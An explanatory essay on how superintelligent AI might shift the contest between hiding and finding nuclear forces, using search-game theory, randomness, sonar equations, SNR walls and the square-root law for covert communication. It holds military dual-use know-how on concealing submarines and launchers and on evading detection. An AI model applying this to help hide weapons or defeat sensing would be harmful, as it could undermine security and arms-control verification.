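# Hiding and finding when both sides are superintelligent

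## The contest between hider and finder

Several states keep part of their nuclear arsenal on submarines and trucks so that no rival can count on destroying all of it in a surprise attack. Rivals want to know where those submarines and trucks are. This is an example of a more general contest between a hider, the side that conceals something, and a finder, the side that tries to locate it. It is an open question how the contest would change if both sides had the help of a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People who have thought about it disagree even on which side would gain.

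*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists 198 road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and 13 submarines that carry 208 missiles between them, with about two of the submarines in maintenance at any time. It estimates that the submarine missiles carry about 704 deployed warheads. The article draws partly on commercial satellite pictures, which are good enough to identify missile silos and naval bases. A silo cannot move, so a rival already knows where to aim. But pictures of a base do not show where a submarine goes after it leaves port, or where a mobile launcher goes after it leaves its garrison. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which China fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific, more than 7,200 kilometres away. Longer range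 lets a submarine reach its target from more of the ocean, so the finder has more water to search.

Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons staying hidden. A state holds back from attacking because it expects the victim's retaliatory force (the weapons meant to survive an attack and strike back) to do it terrible damage. If it could destroy that whole force in one blow, a disarming strike, the threat would be empty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a strike is worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike works, D the damage from nuclear war if it fails, and I the attacker's loss from making the attempt. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With illustrative values of 100 for D and 1 for I, the gain must exceed about 12 when π is 0.9, 102 when π is 0.5, and 910 when π is 0.1.

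The hider can therefore lose some missiles, as long as enough survive to keep π small. If a finder has an independent 90% chance of locating each of ten submarines, it will locate all ten only about 35% of the time. Assuming independence favors the hider, because a new sensor that detects one submarine of a class will probably detect the others too.

### A gap in AI, and parity

Discussions of AI and deterrence often conflate what happens when one side has better AI than the other with what happens when hider and finder have equally capable AI.

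*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, imagines that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, the science of sensing would then be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be at the end of that submarine's service life. But the example speeds up only the finder's research. The paper also lists radar- and infrared-absorbing coatings, which would help the hider, among the advances that could upset deterrence. If both sides have the AI, both kinds of research go faster, so the tenfold figure alone isn't enough to determine who comes out ahead.

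When one side has better AI, there is rarely any doubt that it does better than it otherwise would, but there is disagreement about how much better. The effect can be large. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models the race between states that run secret nuclear weapons programmes and the inspectors and intelligence agencies that look for them. These states are hiding laboratories and enrichment plants, so the numbers do not transfer to missile forces, but the structure of the model is useful. Each side has a score, starting at 50 for the detectors and 20 for the would-be proliferators, and the chance of detection depends only on the difference between the scores. With the baseline settings, the chance of detection is about 89% when the detectors lead by 5 points and about 21% when they trail by 5 points.

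When the two sides have equal scores, the model gives 55%, whether both stand at 50 or both at 100. Allison and Herzog chose a curve that passes through one half at equal scores. They then added a floor of 10%, reasoning that monitoring always has some chance of turning something up, and this raised the result to 55%. The model can therefore be informative about gaps between the scores, but its result for equal scores is an assumption.

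There is some reason to care about parity in its own right, since gaps in AI capability may close or two sides may agree to stay roughly level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that when a field nears a performance ceiling, defenders can no longer count on having the better system, and what matters is whether the capability itself favours offence or defence. Parity in AI is a narrow condition, however, because two states could run identical systems and still differ in coastline, number of submarines, and how many sensors they can afford. The simplest version of the question holds these fixed and raises only the intelligence of the two sides' systems.

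### How the odds move when both sides improve

Let p(h, f) be the finder's chance of success when the hider has capability h and the finder has capability f. This requires a definition of success fixed in advance, such as locating a particular submarine closely enough, and for long enough, to hit it. A gap exists whenever h and f differ. At parity both equal s, and the question is how p(s, s) changes as s grows.

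Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked nearly the same question about investment. They write F(A, D) for the success that an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D, and examine how F(D, D) changes as D grows. If the attacker does better, they call this offensive scaling, and if the attacker does worse, defensive scaling. They object to the older practice of describing the balance by a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack to offset each dollar of defence. Such a ratio assumes that if $3 million offsets $1 million, then $6 million offsets $2 million, which need not be true. For example, an attacker can walk through any gap in a border wall, so a wall along the full length is worth far more than twice a wall along half. The same question can be asked about intelligence, though intelligence may not behave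 like money.

A simple formula helps to see the possibilities. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it:

p = f^a / (f^a + h^b)

The exponent a stands for how steeply extra capability pays off for the finder, and b for how steeply it pays off for the hider. Put both sides at level s and the formula reduces to

p(s, s) = 1 / (1 + s^(b−a))

At s = 1, the finder's chance is one half whatever the exponents are. If the exponents are equal, it stays at one half as s grows. If b exceeds a by 1, the chance falls to 9% at s = 10 and 1% at s = 100, and approaches 0. If a exceeds b by 1, it rises to 91% and 99% at the same values of s, and approaches 1. The chance changes more slowly when the exponents are closer together. If b exceeds a by only 0.1, the finder still has a 33% chance at s = 1,000.

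The same formula shows why an answer about capability gaps can't replace one about parity. If a = 1 and b = 2, a finder with twice the hider's capability finds that lead nearly worthless once both sides are capable enough. It succeeds two times in three at f = 2 and h = 1, one time in six at f = 20 and h = 10, and about one time in fifty at f = 200 and h = 100.

The formula is only a rough guide. It allows p(s, s) to move in only one direction, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe found, in simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, that growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. Capability also has no natural unit. Stretching the scale for s changes the shape of the curve, so its steepness means little, but its direction stays the same as long as both sides share the same scale.

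### What a finder can get wrong

A finder can fail in two ways, which the single measure of success used so far does not distinguish. It can miss a real target, or it can raise a false alarm by mistaking something harmless for a target. Suppose a stretch of ocean is divided into 10,000 squares, ten of which contain a submarine. A detector that misses 10% of submarines and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty squares will, on average, find nine of the submarines and also flag about 100 empty squares. An attacker would then have about 109 places to aim at and no way of knowing which nine contain submarines.

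The finder could make the detector more cautious to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more targets. Making it less cautious would do the reverse. The more the sensor readings from a target differ from those from everything else, the lower both error rates can be at once, and this difference can be measured exactly.

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with the chance of each. Suppose a heat sensor gives a low, medium or high reading, with chances of 20%, 30% and 50% for a missile launcher and 30%, 40% and 30% for an ordinary lorry. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between these chances. Here it is (10 + 10 + 20) / 2 = 20%, usually written 0.2. A distance of 0 would mean that no test on the reading could help distinguish a launcher from a lorry, and a distance of 1 would mean that a single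 reading is always enough to distinguish them.

Whatever rule the finder uses, the share of launchers it catches can exceed the share of lorries it wrongly flags by at most the distance, 0.2. The rule "raise the alarm on a high reading" catches 50% of launchers and flags 30% of lorries, so it already reaches the limit, and no superintelligence can do better with that one reading. But the limit is fixed only for a given set of numbers, and both sides will use their intelligence to change them. The finder might build another sensor or take more readings. Repeated independent readings push the distance towards 1, unless it was 0 to begin with. A clever hider will try to make the launcher's row of numbers look like the lorry's.

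### Hiding as a game

The other piece of theory concerns what each side expects of its opponent. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose a hider parks a launcher in one of two valleys, and the finder has time to search only one but will find the launcher if it picks correctly. If the hider always chooses the north valley, a finder who learns of the habit wins every time, so the hider should toss a coin. A rule like this, which picks among actions at random with chosen probabilities, is called a mixed strategy. The finder then succeeds half the time wherever it looks, and it can guarantee at least that rate by tossing its own coin. One half is therefore the value of the game, the result each side can guarantee by playing its best strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many options has such a value.

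The best probabilities are often uneven. Suppose trees cover the south valley, so that a search there succeeds only half the time even when the launcher is present. The hider's best rule is now to use the south valley two times in three. A search of the north then succeeds with chance 1/3, and so does a search of the south (2/3 × 1/2). The finder can guarantee 1/3 by searching the north one time in three, so the value of the game has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. Better guessing can't raise the finder's chances against a hider who randomises properly, even if the finder knows the hider's rule perfectly. Better engineering can still change the game, since a sensor that works through leaves would bring the value back up to 1/2.

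### The answers on offer, and the evidence

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report, treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic military competitions that AI could alter. Opinions differ on whether the hider or the finder wins.

Finders may gain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence work may make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. If this also holds at parity, p(s, s) rises with s. Hiders may gain instead, in which case p(s, s) falls. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, lean this way when they write that AI's potential for hiders "could offset if not exceed" its use to finders. The balance may also shift for a while and then settle at a level set by physics and resources. Allison and Herzog build something like this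 into their model. They cap the proliferators' score at 120 because materials and throughput bind "even with superintelligent design aids", and their 10% floor keeps detection from ever falling to zero. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that AI has a uniform effect on deterrence, and its effect on detection could also differ from one way of hiding to another.

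Nobody has tested a superintelligence on any of this, so all the evidence is indirect. The firmest evidence is mathematical. The limits given by total variation distance and by the value of a game apply to any intelligence if their assumptions hold, but a real ocean or forest may well violate those assumptions. Physical limits on sensing and concealment are nearly as firm where physicists understand them, although a superintelligence might exploit a physical effect that nobody has thought of using. Next come experiments in which current AI systems hide and seek, or forge and detect, and improve against each other. These are observations, but the patterns they show may not continue among much stronger systems. Simulations such as Allison and Herzog's show what follows from numbers that the modellers judged plausible. Expert judgement comes last. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national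 security figures about how AI will affect relations between states, and none expressed confidence in being able to predict it.

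## How a hider chooses where to hide

The two-valley example extends to any number of places. Suppose a hider parks one missile launcher in one of n equally good shelters, and the finder has time for k looks before the launcher moves again. Each look covers one shelter and always reveals the launcher if it is inside.

The hider can choose one of the n shelters uniformly at random. A finder that looks into k different shelters then has a k/n chance of finding the launcher, whichever ones it picks. Picking each shelter after seeing the result of the last doesn't improve this chance, because when a shelter turns out to be empty, the remaining ones are still equally likely to hold the launcher.

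The finder can also guarantee k/n. It picks its k shelters at random, with every set of k equally likely. Any particular shelter then has a k/n chance of being picked, whatever reasoning led the hider to it. Since each side can guarantee k/n, that is the value of the game.

With 100 shelters and 10 looks, the finder succeeds 10% of the time. As with the two valleys, it gains nothing from knowing the hider's rule, and only a change in k or n, such as more shelters or sensors that allow more looks, can move the figure. While k and n stay fixed and both sides play well, the finder's chance at parity stays the same however capable the two sides become. (This is the chance of finding one launcher. Finding every launcher at once is much harder.)

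### Search games since von Neumann

Von Neumann published a slightly different game of hide-and-seek in 1953. *The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann* (Flood, 1968) gives the rules and a simpler way to solve it. The players have a square grid with a positive number in each cell. The hider picks a cell, and the seeker picks a whole row or column. If that line contains the hider's cell, the hider pays the seeker the number in it. A grid with n rows has n² cells, and each row or column covers n of them. When every number is 1, the seeker therefore wins n/n² of the time, which matches the k/n rule.

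When cells have different values, the hider should hide less often in those worth more to the seeker. Flood's example has cells worth 2 and 10 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. The hider does best by choosing the cell worth 10 one time in 11 and the cell worth 1 ten times in 11. Whichever row or column the seeker picks, it collects 10/11 on average.

*A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) traces the version of the game with separate boxes to a 1963 paper by Bram. In 1965 Rufus Isaacs let the finder travel through a region of space, and in 1979 Shmuel Gal moved the game onto networks. Steve Alpern and Gal set out the theory in a 2003 book. In most of these games the finder keeps searching until it succeeds, and the two sides compete over how long that takes.

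For n equal boxes and a perfect sensor, the search takes (n + 1)/2 looks on average, or 50.5 looks for 100 boxes. If a look at the right box reveals the target only with chance q, Lidbetter gives the average as

n/q − (n − 1)/2

If q is the chance that a look in the right box detects the hidden object, searching 100 boxes takes an average of 150.5 looks at q = 0.5, about 61.6 at q = 0.9, and 50.5 at q = 1. Improving the sensor from q = 0.5 to q = 1 therefore cuts search time by about two-thirds. After that, the finder can search faster only by opening more boxes at once.

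### What a habit gives away

Now suppose the hider puts the launcher in one of ten favourite shelters half the time, perhaps because the roads there are better, and in one of the other ninety the rest of the time. A finder who doesn't know this and searches ten shelters at random still succeeds 10% of the time, but one who has learned the habit searches the ten favourites and succeeds 50% of the time.

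This gain is at most the total variation distance between the hider's actual choices and uniform choices, so small lapses in randomness help the finder only a little. Here the distance is 0.4, exactly the difference between 50% and 10%. If the favourites held the launcher 12% of the time, the distance would be 0.02, and even the best finder could raise its chance of success only from 10% to 12%.

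A finder can easily learn a hider's crude habits. After 20 sightings, the finder in the example should have seen the launcher in a favourite shelter about ten times, compared with about two if the hider chose at random. A superintelligent finder would be better at detecting subtler patterns, such as a preference that appears only in wet weather or when a certain officer is on duty. But even a less intelligent hider can remove all these patterns by drawing lots and obeying the result.

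*Not All Locations Are Created Equal*, a study of how adults hide and look for objects, found that participants did neither uniformly at random. In both real and virtual rooms, they chose corners and edges more often, and the middle less often, when searching than when hiding. They also went farther from their starting point and chose their first three locations closer together when hiding than when searching.

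### When some places are better than others

Real hiding places usually differ in how hard they are to search. If trees cover 50 of the 100 shelters and halve the chance that a look finds a launcher there, the hider should use each covered shelter twice as often as each open one, as it did with the wooded valley. Each covered shelter then holds the launcher with chance 2/150 and each open one with chance 1/150, so ten looks find it 6.7% of the time. If the hider ignored the trees and chose uniformly, the finder could search only open shelters and find the launcher 10% of the time.

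The hider can calculate these odds only if it knows how good the finder's sensor is. If the finder has secretly built one that sees through leaves, it can use its ten looks on covered shelters and succeed 13.3% of the time. The hider could have limited this to 10% by choosing among all the shelters with equal probability. So a hider that suspects the finder has such a sensor may do better to favor covered shelters less.

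In Lidbetter's box games, the finder may look in the same box repeatedly. A natural rule for the hider is to choose each box with probability proportional to t/q, where t is the time a look takes and q is the chance that a look in the right box succeeds. This makes every box an equally worthwhile first look for the finder. Lidbetter shows that the rule is best when every box has the same q, but not always when the q's differ. His counterexample has two boxes, with q's of 1/2 and 15/16. One failed look in the second box is as informative as four failed looks in the first, and the rule doesn't correctly account for the choices this leaves the finder.

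*Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) notes that few cases of this game have been solved, although researchers have studied it since the 1960s. Greater intelligence could help either side here, because a side that solves the game more accurately than its rival may do better. But the game has a value even if nobody can write a formula for it, and Lidbetter cites a 2024 algorithm by Clarkson and Lin that converges on the best strategies for both players. Once both sides play close to those strategies, better calculation helps very little.

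### Movement, supply and the finder's route

A launcher may also leave tracks or pass a camera on the way to its shelter. If the finder can follow 20% of moves all the way to the shelter, it finds the launcher in those cases and in 10% of the rest, or 28% overall. Even a single sighting can narrow the next search. If the launcher can reach only 20 shelters between the sighting and that search, ten looks will find it half the time.

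Isaacs posed a simplified version of this problem, in which a monster hunts a princess in a dark room and neither can sense the other until they are close. Gal solved it in the late 1970s. The princess should go to a random spot, stay there for a moderate time, and then go to another random spot. Constant movement would make her easier to bump into, and a methodical search would eventually reach her if she never moved. Unlike the princess, who can move freely, a launcher has to keep to roads that can bear its weight.

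A launcher has to return for supplies and maintenance to places the finder already knows. Suppose it spends one day in five at a known depot. If the hider picks those days at random, the finder can use one look on the depot and nine on the shelters, and will succeed 20% + 80% × 9/100 = 27.2% of the time. If the hider sends the launcher in exactly every fifth day, an attacker who can choose the date needs only one look. Random timing prevents this, but no choice of timing can lower the 27.2% unless the hider also builds more depots or visits them less often.

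Information can also leak from the finder to the hider. The hider knows in advance where a satellite on a fixed orbit will be, so it can move the launcher while no satellite is overhead. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (Surve, Bopardikar and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the hider sees only the first part of the route. The finder visits several places in some order, and the hider wants it to travel as far as possible before it finds a hidden object. After seeing the first part of the route, the hider may move the object once, for a fixed penalty, to a place the finder hasn't visited yet.

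In one example with six places, the hider's payoff is the distance the searcher travels minus a penalty for moving. With a penalty of 1 per move, the option to move raises this payoff from about 8.0 to 10.8. The benefit shrinks as the penalty grows, and also as the hider gets its information later, when fewer unvisited places remain. The 10.8 figure overstates the payoff because the calculation assumes the hider knows the rest of the searcher's route.

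Surve and colleagues also model a finder who expects the hider to move. In an example with three places, the hider's payoff is 3.33 without the option to move, 3.65 when the finder doesn't expect a move, and 2.91 when it does. The last figure can't be right for a real contest, since the hider could guarantee 3.33 by staying put. It is too low because the model lets the finder plan the rest of its route as if it knew the original hiding place. If the finder knows only that a move is possible, and the hider sees only the start of the route, the payoff must lie between 3.33 and 3.65, so seeing part of the route adds at most 0.32 to the hider's payoff.

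### Where the randomness comes from

A hider who picks a new place at random every night needs new random bits every night. One coin toss supplies one bit, and a choice among 100 shelters takes about 6.6 bits. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) analyzes what happens when a player has too few random bits. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Hiding in one of two equally good valleys is the same game, with the finder trying to match the hider. Playing n rounds perfectly takes n coin tosses.

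Suppose each win counts as 1 and each loss as −1. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if the hider has fewer than (1 − γ)n coin tosses for n rounds, a finder with unlimited computing power can score at least γ per round on average. For example, a hider with just under 50 tosses for 100 rounds loses about 75 rounds, instead of the 50 it would lose with enough tosses.

The proof also gives the finder a method. Fifty tosses can produce only 2^50 different sequences of moves, or about a million billion. The finder lists them all and in each round guesses the move that comes next in most of the remaining sequences. Whenever it guesses wrong, it can cross off at least half of the list. This assumes that the finder learns after each round where the hider was. With two valleys, a failed search reveals this, but with 100 shelters and ten looks it usually doesn't, so a real finder would learn more slowly.

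The list doubles in length with every extra toss, so it soon becomes too long for any physical computer to work through. That gives the hider a less demanding option, which relies on one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for instance, but recovering them from the product seems to be hard for ordinary computers. Formally, a computer can evaluate a one-way function in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. But any polynomial-size procedure given the output for a random input must almost always fail to find an input that produces that output. For every power c, its chance of success falls below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

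A pseudorandom generator uses a similar difficulty to stretch a short, truly random seed into a long sequence. No polynomial-size test can tell the sequence from real coin tosses, except with an advantage that shrinks in the same way. Cryptographers call two such distributions computationally indistinguishable, which is a much weaker property than having a small total variation distance. A 256-bit seed can produce only 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences of a million bits, so the distance from true randomness is almost 1. A finder with unlimited computing power could therefore tell the difference, but a finder with a real computer could not if the generator is sound.

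Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players must run in polynomial time, they can come very close to perfect play with far fewer than n tosses, but only if one-way functions exist. A thousand tosses could then replace a million, if the numbers are large enough for the theorem to apply. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the necessity of one-way functions to every repeated two-player zero-sum game. Without them, an efficient opponent can profit from any player whose supply of randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

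Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so a more intelligent finder might discover a fast way to reverse the functions that cryptographers rely on. It might also find a flaw in a particular generator, or steal the seed. If none of these works, intelligence can't make up for the lack of computing power. A finder that tried 10^30 seeds per second would need about 10^47 seconds to try every 256-bit seed, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

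The hider can also take its random bits from a physical process, such as radioactive decay or electrical noise. The guarantee from n true coin tosses then holds against a finder with unlimited computing power, whether or not one-way functions exist. Twenty launchers that each choose among 100 shelters every day for ten years need only about 485,000 bits, or roughly 60 kilobytes. A physical source can be biased, but the hider can combine several independent sources so that the result is uniform as long as any one of them is. The hider still has to keep the results secret, and choosing each day's shelters that day leaves less to steal than keeping a ten-year list.

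### Language models as hiders

An AI system that chooses hiding places might not choose them at random. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had language models play hide-and-seek by naming a hiding spot in each round. The only skill involved was being unpredictable. The models received the list of spots and the history of the game. The seeker was a simple program that read the probability the model gave each spot and always searched the most likely one.

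West and Potts compared a base model, Llama 3.1, which had only learned to predict text, with four aligned versions of it, which were trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They tested each at two sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A hider who chose every spot with equal probability would escape about 85% of the time, which corresponds to seven spots. The models escaped in the following share of rounds:

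| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Llama-Instruct | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Tulu, trained on example answers | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| Tulu, trained on preferences | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Tulu, full recipe | 22.4% | 33.2% |

Even the better base model fell about ten points short of the ideal, and the worst aligned model lost more than three rounds in four. The models showed the same weakness when West and Potts asked them for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The aligned versions strongly favored 7, and the larger models were farther from uniform than the smaller ones. A model that is more capable on ordinary benchmarks is not necessarily a better hider. But these models are small by current standards, and few real finders could read a hider's probabilities directly.

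Newer models may understand the problem well and still fail at it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) searched the written reasoning of models playing matching pennies for certain phrases. Qwen3.8 27B mentioned Nash, as in Nash equilibrium, in 98.9% of 2,880 replies, a mixed strategy in 91.0%, and a random device in only 40.6%. In another task, which set target odds for choosing between two letters, Gemma 4 31B mentioned a random device in 99.7% of its replies, and in about two-thirds of them it also made up an outcome for the device. Yet in 3,840 replies where the odds were uneven, it never chose the less likely letter. A finder could catch a hider that behaved this way by always looking in the more likely place.

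The wording of the game also matters. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave models an uneven version of matching pennies and then a nearly identical game in different words. With the new wording, the models were much less likely to look for the game-theoretic solution. They tried to guess what the opponent would think, and their choices became erratic.

A model that can run a program can easily get random numbers, since most programming languages include a function that generates them. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tests whether models see that they need randomness and choose to use it, without requiring them to produce it. The models play a game based on an old Chinese story about horse racing, where the best strategy is to randomise, and the system gives them random options it has already generated.

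## Hiding by reducing the signature

A hider that picks its shelters at random can still be found if the finder looks in the right one. It can lower that risk by reducing the sound, heat, radar echo and other traces that sensors respond to. The finder can try to extract more information from its sensor data, and greater intelligence helps with this, but no finder can extract information that its sensors never recorded.

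### The ceiling on analysis

Let X stand for the truth (say, whether a submarine is nearby), Y for the sensor recording, and Z for anything the finder computes from that recording. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, the result of analyzing the recording can't contain more information about the submarine than the recording does.

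With the heat sensor described earlier, for example, a single reading supplies about 0.03 bits of the one bit needed to tell a launcher from a lorry when the two are equally common. No software can raise the total variation distance above 0.2. Software that reports only "high" or "not high" preserves that distance, while software that reports only "low" or "not low" reduces it to 0.1.

In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) state that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 minus this distance, and that the best possible test reaches this limit. Most finders do worse, because building the best test requires knowing exactly how readings behave with and without a target. A more intelligent finder can learn this more accurately and get closer to the limit. It may also know from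 other sources that submarines favour certain waters, which changes its odds before it examines the recording, but the limit still applies to whatever the recording adds.

To raise the limit on what it can detect, the finder has to record more. It can install better sensors, put them closer to the target, listen for longer, or measure a different physical effect. It might also discover that instruments built for another purpose, such as earthquake sensors on the seabed, already pick up traces of submarines.

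### Listening for a faint noise

Passive sonar listens for the sounds a submarine makes. Engineers measure these sounds in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. The passive sonar equation adds up everything that helps or hinders detection:

signal excess = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

SL is the source level, the strength of the submarine's sound near the hull. TL is the transmission loss, or how much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar, and NL is the background noise level. AG is the array gain from combining many hydrophones (underwater microphones) so that sound from one direction adds up while the noise partly cancels. DT is the detection threshold, the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which the finder can keep its errors acceptably rare. The finder detects the submarine if the signal excess is zero or more.

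Suppose the source level is 120 dB, the noise level is 70 dB, the array gain is 20 dB, and the detection threshold is −10 dB. The finder can then tolerate a transmission loss of 120 − 70 + 20 + 10 = 80 dB. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss at r metres is 20 log₁₀(r) dB. It reaches 80 dB at 10 kilometres.

If the hider makes the submarine 10 dB quieter, the finder can tolerate only 70 dB of loss, which occurs at about 3.2 kilometres. Each further cut of 10 dB divides the range by 3.2 again. The effect is larger where the surface and the seabed trap the sound, so that it spreads like a ripple on a pond. There the loss in decibels grows half as fast with distance, so a 10 dB cut divides the range by ten.

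The finder can make up for the 10 dB in several ways:

| What the finder changes | Change needed to offset 10 dB of quieting |
|---|---|
| Distance to the submarine, spherical spreading | 3.2 times closer |
| Hydrophones in one array, with independent noise at each | 10 times as many |
| Separate arrays covering the same area, spherical spreading | 10 times as many |
| Listening time, if the sound resembles random noise | 100 times longer |
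| Listening time, if the finder knows the exact waveform | 10 times longer |

The factor of 100 follows from a bound in the proof by Bash and colleagues. Suppose both the background and the target's sound behave like random noise, and let s be the ratio of the target's power to the background's. After n independent samples, the total variation distance is at most

(s/2) × √(n/2)

With s = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, the ceiling is about 0.35. If the hider cuts its signature by 10 dB, s falls to 0.001 and the ceiling drops to 0.035. The finder then needs a million samples to bring the ceiling back to 0.35.

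In the sonar example, a finder that needed one minute to detect the submarine at 10 kilometres would now need 100 minutes. A submarine moving at 5 knots covers about 15 kilometres in that time, so it may have left the area before the finder has heard enough to detect it. A capable finder can partly solve this by testing many possible tracks against the recording. But each extra track tested adds another chance of a false alarm, and the sound is still too faint when the submarine is farther away.

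A steady hum from a pump or a propeller is very dangerous to the hider, as the last row of the table shows. A finder that knows the waveform can add up the sound itself instead of just its power, which suppresses background noise much faster. A hider with limited money for quieting should therefore remove predictable sounds first.

### When listening longer doesn't help

So far we have assumed that the finder knows exactly how loud the background is. In the sea it can only estimate this, and the error in its estimate limits how quiet a target it can detect, however long it listens.

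The simplest detector for a noise-like sound, called an energy detector, measures the total power and raises the alarm when it is higher than normal. If the finder knows the normal level only to within 1 dB, the true background could be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.26 times the estimate. If the background is 0.79 and a submarine adds 0.46, the total is about 1.26, the same as a background at the top of the range with no submarine. Listening longer would measure that total more precisely, but the finder still couldn't tell whether it included a submarine.

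Rahul Tandra and Anant Sahai, who studied the problem for radio receivers, called this kind of threshold an "SNR wall" in 2008, after the signal-to-noise ratio. If the true noise power may be up to ρ times higher or lower than the estimate, the energy detector's wall is at

s = ρ − 1/ρ

For an uncertainty of 1 dB, ρ is 1.26 and the wall is at 0.46, or −3.3 dB. The detection threshold of −10 dB in the sonar example is below this wall, so the finder can't reach it. Even a finder that listened forever would have a range of only about 4.6 kilometres, instead of the 10 calculated above.

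The finder can lower the wall by learning more about the background noise, for example by measuring it at nearby frequencies where submarines are silent, or by predicting it from the wind, the shipping and the weather. A superintelligent finder should be very good at this kind of modelling. Reducing the uncertainty from 1 dB to 0.1 dB moves the wall from −3.3 dB to −13.4 dB, and the range could then grow to about 15 kilometres if the finder listened for long enough. The wall is also a worst case. A finder that knows how often each noise level occurs can still do somewhat better than chance below it, though more listening won't bring its error rate to zero.

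Another approach is to use a detector that doesn't require an estimate of the noise level. A signal from one source makes the readings at several receivers rise and fall together, while independent noise at each receiver does not. An eigenvalue detector measures this correlation. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) compared it with an energy detector in simulations of radio signals. The energy detector was slightly better when given the exact noise level, but much worse when the noise level was uncertain by 0.5 to 2 dB. Taking more samples improved the eigenvalue detector but, under that uncertainty, hardly changed the energy detector's performance.

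For a while the best-known eigenvalue detector appeared to have no wall. Then Bollig, Disch and colleagues (2016), in *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing*, proved that it has one when the finder is unsure how strongly the noise is correlated. The new detector had replaced the need to know one property of the noise with the need to know another, its correlation. Noise in the ocean is normally correlated, because sound from distant ships and breaking waves reaches several hydrophones at once.

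The hider can exploit this dependence by making the background harder to predict. Devices that emit sound at irregular strengths could raise the finder's uncertainty from 0.1 dB to 1 dB. Against an energy detector with plenty of time, that would protect the submarine as well as 10 dB of quieting. The devices needn't be loud enough to drown out the submarine, but they have to be spread widely so that they don't give away roughly where it is. Clark, in *US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More*, argues that American submarines will need to suppress or confuse Chinese and Russian sensors as well as keep quiet. (Decoys that imitate a submarine are a different method.)

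The sea also changes by itself. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming alters the way sound travels underwater, and concludes that it will affect submarines' ability to hide. Both sides will have to keep updating their models of the sea, the finder to separate a target from the background and the hider to find places where its sound doesn't carry.

### Sending a message without being noticed

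A submarine can receive radio orders without transmitting, but a hidden force may have to transmit, for instance to acknowledge an order. Bash and colleagues prove that a sender who must keep the finder's chance of detection low can transmit only about √n bits in n symbols, a limit called the square-root law.

The law follows from the bound on listening. To keep s√n constant, the sender must reduce its power in proportion to 1/√n as the message gets longer. At such low power, the bits each symbol can carry are proportional to the power, so n symbols can carry a total proportional to n/√n, which is √n. If the sender holds the total variation distance to 0.1 and its ally's receiver is as noisy as the finder's, then with ideal coding a million symbols can carry roughly 200 bits and 100 million can carry roughly 2,000, which is enough for a position report but not for a photograph.

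If the sender tries to send more than on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel, then as n grows, either the finder becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the ally can no longer read the message reliably. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extended this square root law to a broad class of other channels and calculated the exact constants.

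The guarantee holds however cleverly the finder analyses the signal, provided that the sender and ally share a secret codebook in advance and the sender knows a minimum for the noise in the finder's receiver. Bash and colleagues suggest using the thermal noise of the best receiver currently available as this minimum. A superintelligent finder might build a quieter receiver, which would make that minimum too high. A sender who knows no minimum can still communicate covertly, but the number of bits must grow more slowly than √n.

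There are also exceptions in the hider's favour. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes a channel that carries the message in the timing of packets in a queue, where the number of covert bits can grow in direct proportion to n. Similarly, if the finder depends on a detector with an SNR wall, the sender can keep the signal just below the wall and transmit at a constant rate for as long as the wall remains.

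### Submarines against sonar

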